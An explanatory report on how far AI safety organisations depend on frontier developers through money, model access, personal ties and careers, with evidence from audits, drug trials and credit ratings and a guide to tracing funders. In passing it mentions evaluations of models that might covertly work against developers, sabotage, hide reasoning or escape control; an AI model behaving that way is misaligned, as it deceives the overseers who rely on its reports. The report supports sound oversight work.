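# Independence of AI safety organisations: funding, governance, choice of jurisdiction and legal review

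## What independence means for an AI safety organisation

An AI safety organisation is a body outside the AI companies that researches, tests or advises on the risks of advanced AI. It studies systems from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies control the models and their training records, and they compete with safety organisations for specialists. Some of their investors and employees also fund AI safety work. Such an organisation therefore usually needs something from the companies it studies, and readers of its findings have to decide how much that dependence matters.

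Much of what the public knows about this problem comes from METR, a US nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. METR has published frank accounts of its own ties and of the terms on which companies give it access.

### Five kinds of organisation

A research nonprofit, such as GovAI, which works on how governments and companies should manage AI, studies the risks and publishes what it learns. A tie to a developer does more harm to its choice of subjects than to any single result, because readers can usually check an argument or repeat an experiment but cannot examine a study that was never started.

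An evaluator tests a developer's models or safety practices and reports on them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is an evaluator. METR is both an evaluator and a research nonprofit. Evaluators need the most independence from developers because they often work from material that outsiders never see. When an evaluator judges a risk to be low based on confidential documents, outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

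Advocacy groups try to change law or opinion. PauseAI, for instance, campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful models. The public doesn't expect such a group to be neutral but does need to know who funds it, because a campaign on AI law misleads people if a company secretly funds it.

A grantmaker decides which of the others can afford to exist, so its biases spread. If it shies away from one line of criticism, that line may go unfunded at a dozen organisations with no company ties of their own. Large grantmakers have rules for this: Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers disclosure and also the conflicts that arise while staff investigate and recommend grants. (Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving.)

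Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models with public money. They don't have to raise funds, but they may still need developers to grant access, and they answer to ministers who may be seeking investment from the same companies. The institutes can also depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces the roles of ten institutes in three joint testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. The researchers found no record of Kenya running a model itself. Its staff were credited as co-authors, but that does not show that Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

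### Conflict of interest, and independence in fact and in appearance

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgment others trust someone to make impartially, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in the company being tested has a conflict even if all their reports are correct, so identifying a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. The usual remedies are to give up the tie, disclose it, or remove the person from the decision (recusal). METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

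A further distinction, from financial auditing, is between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing sways their judgment, and independent in appearance if they have no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt this. Rules mostly target appearance, because outsiders cannot observe whether an auditor's judgment is swayed and people are poor judges of their own bias. The law requires company auditors to be independent in both senses, while most AI safety organisations are bound only by their own policies and contracts.

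A review can be independent in fact without appearing so to outsiders. In October 2025 METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company modified nothing, and METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone because of the process. If that is right, the review was independent in fact, but a sceptic has only the two parties' word for it. A year later Anthropic had a stronger power, the right to veto or redact another METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) recorded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it again redacted nothing. Disclosing the veto was still worthwhile, because a veto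 can influence an author even if the company never uses it.

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also require that the evaluator have the means to run and repeat the tests, and an institution stable enough to keep doing so. Without these, an evaluator that is free to publish its findings could still lose the computing it needs to continue testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a shorter test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the requirement of operational independence could exclude an evaluator whose daily work runs on the company's free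 model access.

### From informal tests to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. In 2022 and 2023 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* (2024), METR corrected people who had taken these tests for audits. It said that it had audited neither model and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The tests were pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a release. The testers also had too little access. OpenAI acknowledged in its published account of GPT-4 that they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks)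 and never had the final version, which had improved in ways relevant to the tests.

By the October 2025 review, METR had access to much more. It read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report and an internal critique of it, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. One assumption concerned training that might teach a model to hide things in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and parts of the risk report changed as a result. METR also wanted to interview employees to check the company's answers against what they believed, but it had done only one such interview by the time it published.

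Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model in its final form, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That is too late to catch a danger that arises while the company is using the model internally. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers promised to embed evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes embedding as giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. The first agreements have followed, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of its chief executive's pledge.

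Evaluators' access has improved enormously since 2023, but it is still premature to call embedded evaluators auditors. When Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply some of them, it conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and there are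 no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

### Five channels of dependence

An AI safety organisation can depend on a developer through money, in-kind support, model access, personal ties, and shared beliefs or career prospects. Even if it completely removes one of these dependencies, the developer may still influence it through the others.

Financial dependence is the easiest kind to see. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it was once open to donations from their employees. Its head, Beth Barnes, told prospective donors on a forum that METR could accept such donations if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its total funding. Barnes listed this practice among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

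In-kind support is help other than money, chiefly free model use, computing credits and early access. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and bill model use. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that an organisation is not independent if it refuses cash but accepts tokens that Gyges values in the millions. A stronger form of the objection is that the provider can take the support back. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may withdraw them.

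Model access is harder to replace than either, because donors can't buy an evaluator access to an unreleased system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had the right to approve the public report. But METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that this shaped the exercise. It let any company leave silently before approving the release of its information. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible on its own, but all of them favour the companies.

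Closer access does not remove the difficulty. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers this, so they can at least discount the assessment's conclusions accordingly.

Personal ties are common in a field this small. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Those rules do not apply to METR, and a shared office is not evidence that friendship ever altered a finding. But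 Gyges has a point about appearances, because an informed outsider would wonder whether sharing an office affected METR's independence.

The last channel of influence, through careers and shared beliefs, is the least visible. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same pool. Barnes wrote that METR must hire staff who might otherwise work at the companies, and METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with theirs. A researcher who may apply to a developer in two years has a reason to be tactful now, even if nobody asks. Shared beliefs are harder still to notice, because people who accept a company's account of the dangers may never look for dangers it omits. METR's 2025 review, for example, kept to the scope of Anthropic's own report, which left out political bias and help for novices making biological weapons. Hiring only outsiders has a drawback too. Barnes's reason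 for hiring from the same pool is that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models, and few people outside that pool can follow those arguments.

### Boards, charities, companies and foundations

An organisation's legal form determines who has the authority to deal with such ties, and what the law will make them do.

A board of directors holds final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and rules on conflicts that staff cannot settle. Directors in the United States must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the organisation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). A nonprofit has no shareholders, and many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, so the other directors may be the only people who can remove a director whose ties have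 become a problem.

A US charity is usually a nonprofit corporation that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. It generally pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not pass its earnings to insiders or take part in election campaigns, and it may lobby only within limits. Advocacy groups that want to lobby freely often set up a 501(c)(4) organisation, whose donors get no charitable deduction. A charity with broad enough support counts as a public charity and is exempt from the stricter rules for private foundations.

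A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit. It can pay dividends to shareholders and owes ordinary taxes. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public cannot. An evaluator can also take this form and raise capital from investors, but assessing its independence then includes checking those investors' holdings in AI companies.

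A grantmaking foundation exists mainly to give money to others. The typical US private foundation gets its wealth from one person, family or company. It must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets a year, and the tax code penalises most dealings between the foundation and its insiders. These rules guard against self-enrichment, but they do not require a donor whose fortune is largely in AI shares to sell them before funding AI safety work. Some grantmakers are not foundations but advise wealthy donors or combine gifts from many of them, which can make the original source of a grant hard to see.

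### The questions in order

Founders, funders and readers face much the same questions, and the early answers narrow the later ones.

1. Does the source of an organisation's money change what it finds, and if so by how much?
2. How much of the money began with an AI company, its investors or its staff, however many hands it passed through on the way?
3. Which money should the organisation accept, on what conditions, and what should it turn down?
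4. Which legal form, board and staff rules will hold up when a large donor or a developer pushes?
5. Where should it incorporate, and where should its people work?
6. What must a lawyer check before a test begins or a report comes out?
7. How far should it stand from the company at each stage, from planning a test to publishing the result?
8. What does the law require of those who assess companies, and could developers pay into a common fund outside their control instead of paying evaluators directly?

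## Does the source of money change the findings?

In other fields, assessments tend to favour whoever pays for them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, drug trials and credit ratings, where companies have long paid for assessments of themselves or their products. There is less research on academics who take technology companies' money, and little beyond anecdote on AI safety organisations.

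### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly picked group of about half the 473 plants studied in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

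The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of actually taking the measurements. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover that cost. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

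The ordinary audits were often false. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of ordinary plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it. Engineers who measured the same pollutant at those plants found 59 per cent of readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. So the result doesn't depend on the experiment having attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

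Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator closing plants or cutting off their power mainly for extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest audit.

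The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from changing who pays, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors paid from a central pool would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing the numbers. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But that compares one year with the next, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

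Gujarat already had safeguards against bad audits. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. Auditors still invented readings despite these rules. A conflict-of-interest policy alone may likewise fail to protect an AI safety organisation's findings.

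The design would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney and take a second reading, but no equivalent instrument can check an evaluator's judgment that a model poses little risk of sabotage. And the factories cut their pollution because a regulator could shut them down, whereas a more honest report on an AI model may change nothing at the developer if nobody has the power to act on it.

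### Drug trials and credit ratings

Medicine has far more data, though sponsors are not randomly assigned to studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

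The usual flaws in study quality don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients or reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked only for these flaws would therefore miss the bias.

Some of the gap could be innocent, because a company may pay mostly for trials of products it already has good reason to think will work. But that wouldn't explain why the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own data less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). That looks more like spin.

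Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), but the review graded the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had only four papers on harms, which are what AI evaluators mostly report on, and its estimate was compatible with sponsored studies finding much less harm or much more than other studies. Medicine therefore gives good grounds for expecting funders to affect claims that a product works, but much weaker grounds for estimating their effect on claims that it is safe.

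Effects may be much larger in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language-processing research, cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition science in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

Credit rating agencies are a closer parallel to AI evaluators, because investors can't easily check the risks themselves and rely on the agencies' judgment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank or company that issued a bond usually chose the agency that would rate it and paid the fee. Duflo and colleagues describe two later studies of the effects of this arrangement. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that did much of the damage in the crisis.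 The agency evidently had people who could see the problem, because its internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of money, although the researchers had no control over who paid the agencies.

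In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would charge for their ratings up front. That makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes, but the issuer still chooses the agency. Cost recovery in AI has the same weakness. The developer covers the cost of an evaluation whatever the result, so the evaluator gains nothing from a favourable finding this time, but it may still want to be hired again.

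### Technology companies and the academics who study them

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports a 2020 finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that the large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received its money. The finding does not show that these ties changed anyone's results. Ties this common also make the question harder to study, because few academics without them are available for comparison.

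*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares AI papers funded by large technology companies with publicly funded papers and papers with no funding. The company-funded papers attract more citations, and their own references are more insular and more recent. This suggests that company money affects which research other researchers notice. The study did not measure whether the findings favour the funders.

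The most detailed recent work covers social media research, which depends on some of the same companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. They found that 49 per cent of the articles had authors with such ties, but only 20 per cent mentioned a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules covered.

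A small group of researchers accounted for most of these relationships. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79 per cent of the total years of company support. But the researchers with ties were often prominent. Authors with six or more papers in the set almost always had a tie, and academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that company-linked people wrote or vetted about 80 per cent of the articles, including likely ties among anonymous reviewers.

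Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. They say they can't prove that money changed what anyone studied. A company might well prefer that scientists study users' mistakes rather than its own design choices, but researchers already interested in users' mistakes may have been the ones who sought company data. The definition of a tie is also broad. It includes having written a paper with a Google employee four years ago, which is a much weaker connection than being on Google's payroll.

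None of these studies tests whether AI researchers with company funding find company models safer than researchers without it do. Company control of data may be a bigger problem than funding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products, so even a researcher who refuses every grant still has to ask them for data.

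### Who would sign a statement against Anthropic?

For AI safety organisations, the most pointed allegation concerns a public letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. The CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

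Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that month that other groups had supported the statement privately but feared for their relationships or their funding. If he is right, groups kept their criticism private for those reasons, even if nobody at Anthropic threatened them. But this is one man's account of other people's motives, and he had an interest in making the statement look more popular than its list of signatories suggested. Someone who thought the wording unfair might also have found it easier to cite funding worries than to tell the organiser.

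The list is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. The roughly 90 names displayed on the statement's website include the heads of several groups that campaign for stricter limits on AI, among them PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence works on AI evaluation, is also listed, but nobody on the displayed list gives METR, Apollo Research or GovAI as an affiliation. Evaluators have the most to lose from offending a developer because they need access to its models. They also have a legitimate reason not to sign such statements, because a tester that has declared a company unsafe will struggle to persuade anyone that its next assessment is impartial.

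Many people in the field criticise Anthropic openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. METR has also questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Its criticism is more telling because it relies on Anthropic for access.

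METR's example shows that dependence doesn't make criticism impossible. It is only weak evidence against the claim that dependence makes criticism rarer or milder, because unpublished criticism can't be counted. So Hendrycks's account and METR's record could both be accurate.

Some critics even suspect that companies manufacture warnings about AI catastrophe to make the technology sound powerful or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. That is decent evidence that the fear doesn't depend on a company salary, though Abdalla and Abdalla's figures show that academics can have company ties too. The survey has little bearing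 on whether an evaluator would soften its verdict on a particular model.

The dispute also shows why bias is harder to define here than in medicine. A drug maker wants a trial to show that its drug works. A developer may want an evaluator to find its model safe, but it might also gain if the evaluator found that the model was dangerously capable, or that a rival's was worse. Anyone testing for bias would have to decide in advance which result the funder preferred.

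### How influence works, and what disclosure can do about it

A developer or donor can affect published findings without asking anybody to lie.

A company can influence the findings by choosing an evaluator who already agrees with it, which leaves it no need to apply pressure later. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control who tests, what they test and what becomes public, whether they invite an evaluation or pay for one. (Chowdhury, as noted, signed the statement against Anthropic.) Grantmakers can have the same effect if they fund only the groups they find reasonable, even if no grantee changes what it writes.

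Disclosing who pays an auditor does little to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. In Gujarat, it was no secret that the plants paid their auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely used them. People who knew about the conflict could discount the reports, but they still didn't have the reports that stricter auditors would have written. Someone other than the company has to choose the auditor, as the researchers did when they assigned auditors at random.

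Influence over the questions is harder to spot, because every answer may be correct. The University of Sydney lists the framing of questions and the design of a study among the ways a drug company can affect the outcome. In AI, for example, METR's 2025 review of Anthropic kept to the scope of the company's own report. A funding disclosure doesn't show what the work left out, so it is more useful for an evaluator to publish who set the scope, what it asked to examine and what the company refused. These details cover only a single assessment. Finding out whether a whole field has drifted away from a subject requires comparing many organisations' work, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media.

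Softened wording is easier to detect. In the drug studies whose conclusions went beyond their data, for example, a reader who had both could see the mismatch. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* adds that authors can protect a company by overstating how uncertain an unwelcome result is. Disclosure helps most with this problem, provided it covers the evidence as well as the funding. Where the evidence is confidential, readers can at least take into account details such as METR's admission that it dropped some unflattering claims.

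Disclosure is almost useless when an organisation stays silent, because a declaration of interests is attached to a publication. A test that an organisation never ran, or ran and then shelved, carries no declaration. Organisations can partly remedy this by announcing each evaluation when it starts, so that outsiders notice if no report appears. Such announcements can't reveal that an organisation considered criticising a developer and decided against it.

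Voluntary disclosure is also unreliable. More than half of the articles with industry ties in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample did not disclose them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* objects that a 2024 paper on how evidence should guide AI policy did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

### The missing evidence on AI safety organisations

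No published study appears to compare the findings of AI safety organisations by funding source. Such a comparison would be difficult because only a handful of evaluators have had deep access to frontier models, and they have studied different models at different times under different terms. If METR criticises one company less than another, the reason might be funding, or the second company's model might be more dangerous.

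Researchers could gather better evidence in several ways. Two evaluators, one with ties to the developer and one without, could assess the same model from the same documents without seeing each other's drafts. People who don't know who wrote a report could score how well its conclusions match its evidence. Researchers could also use funding records to check whether groups that call for binding limits on developers grow more slowly than groups of similar quality that don't, but many organisations don't yet publish enough about their donors.

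The cheapest first step would be an anonymous survey asking staff how often, if ever, they had dropped a project, cut a criticism or declined to sign a statement because of a funder or a developer. It would directly test Hendrycks's allegation and would not need any developer's permission.

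## Tracing an organisation's money back to AI companies

An AI safety organisation that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on donors whose wealth comes from shares in those companies. Tracing this takes four steps: reading the organisation's list of funders, checking it against tax filings, searching the funders' grant databases, and finding out what the funders own. The last step is the hardest, and a public dispute about METR in September 2026 centred on what its funders owned.

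### Following a grant back to its source

A good funder page gives names, dates and amounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. The page shows that Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74m in March 2026, $600,000 in July and $22.7m in October, about $26m in total for the year. METR names more than a dozen funders but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

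Tax filings fill some of the gaps. Most US charities file a yearly public return, Form 990, which separates donations from fees for services. METR's return for 2024, summarised on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows income of $13.6m, with 99.7 per cent from donations and none from fees. It doesn't name the donors, because a public charity may remove their names from the published copy.

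Researchers can identify some of an organisation's donors from the donors' own tax returns. A charity must list the US organisations to which it gave more than $5,000, and a private foundation must list its grants on its return, Form 990-PF. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database for fundraisers, matches METR with three grants in 2024, from the Alignment Research Center, from Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, and from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages giving accounts for wealthy people. The grants total less than $5m, well under half of METR's income that year. Two of the three donors are also intermediaries, so the record doesn't show whose money they gave. Intermediaries also obscure the sources of smaller gifts. METR's *Why donate?* page recommends giving through the website every.org, which passes donations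 on in batches.

A single year's return can mislead because US charities often record a grant for several years as income in the year the donor promises it. Several years of returns give a fairer picture. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, had income of $10m in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the unsigned newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It still spent $2.9m in 2024. METR's 2024 return does not show its earlier funding, which will be in the filings of the Alignment Research Center, its former parent. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal that year's surplus, which means that this legal entity started the year with nothing.

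Returns are also slow to appear. With an extension, a charity can file up to ten and a half months after its financial year ends, so a gift made early in that year may not appear in a public filing for almost two years. Organisations outside the United States usually do not file Form 990.

Grant databases can show where an intermediary got its money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recorded a $10.5m gift to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, for RAND's chief executive to spend at his discretion. An organisation that received some of this money might truthfully list RAND as its funder.

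The last thing to trace is the funder's own wealth. A private foundation's tax return includes a balance sheet and a schedule of investments, as in Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023. Individuals file no comparable public document. US rules require a company's prospectus to list only directors, top executives and holders of more than 5 per cent of its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) should list these people and institutions, but an investor could own billions of dollars of the company's shares without reaching 5 per cent.

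### The largest sources and what they own

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine's (2026) *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Good Ventures, a foundation that has no full-time staff and follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations, according to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures* article. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page lists assets of $7.94bn in June 2024 and charitable payments of $377m over the preceding year.

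*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336m to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all the funding that could be tracked. The paper also gives $336m as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which can't be right because Good Ventures alone paid out more than that in one year.

Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but Siviq's *Cari Tuna* page, compiled from tax filings, lists Tuna on the boards of four other organisations, including the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Coefficient Giving Advisors. If Good Ventures did receive the shares, its tax return for the year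 to June 2025 should show them.

The couple's money is also tied to a second AI developer, Meta. Most of Moskovitz's wealth comes from a founding stake of about 2 per cent in the company, according to the unofficial Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page. That figure is uncertain. Bloomberg stopped counting the stake in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed its size, and lowered its estimate of his fortune by about $18bn.

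Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124m funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a panel of advisers recommends grants. Nine of the twelve advisers on the 2025 round agreed to be named in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who also comments on evaluators and developers. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the round's expected total as $34.9m, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share that went to AI at about 86 per cent. The fund expected to give $10m to $20m in the main track of its 2026 round, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. As a private individual, Tallinn doesn't have to publish how much of his fortune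 is in Anthropic shares.

Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, created thousands of possible new donors when it listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and fell towards $1 trillion within ten days. Its seven co-founders had already promised, without naming recipients, to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued at $37.8bn before the listing.

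*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The projection covers all causes, and Berger's organisation advises wealthy donors. But if 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400m a year, more than Good Ventures gave to all causes in the year to June 2024.

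Donations from AI companies' staff will be harder to trace than foundation money. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money and makes grants on the donor's advice. The charity's tax return names the recipient but not the donor who advised the grant. Pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts and choose the grantees themselves, make tracing harder still. METR refuses gifts that frontier developers' employees make or direct, but an employee could give to a pooled fund that later decides independently to support METR. Former employees often keep their shares, so checking a donor's current employer isn't enough.

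When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130bn, and kept the power to appoint the company's board. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25bn to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It controls the company whose shares it holds, unlike Moskovitz and Tallinn, who bought minority stakes in a company that other people run. An evaluator should therefore treat a grant from the foundation as money from OpenAI, even though the foundation is a charity.

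### Calculating exposure

Direct exposure is money from a developer, or from a body that controls the developer or is under its control. Indirect exposure is the part of an organisation's other income that comes from wealth tied to a developer. One can estimate it by multiplying each grant by the share of the funder's wealth or income that depends on the developer, then adding the results.

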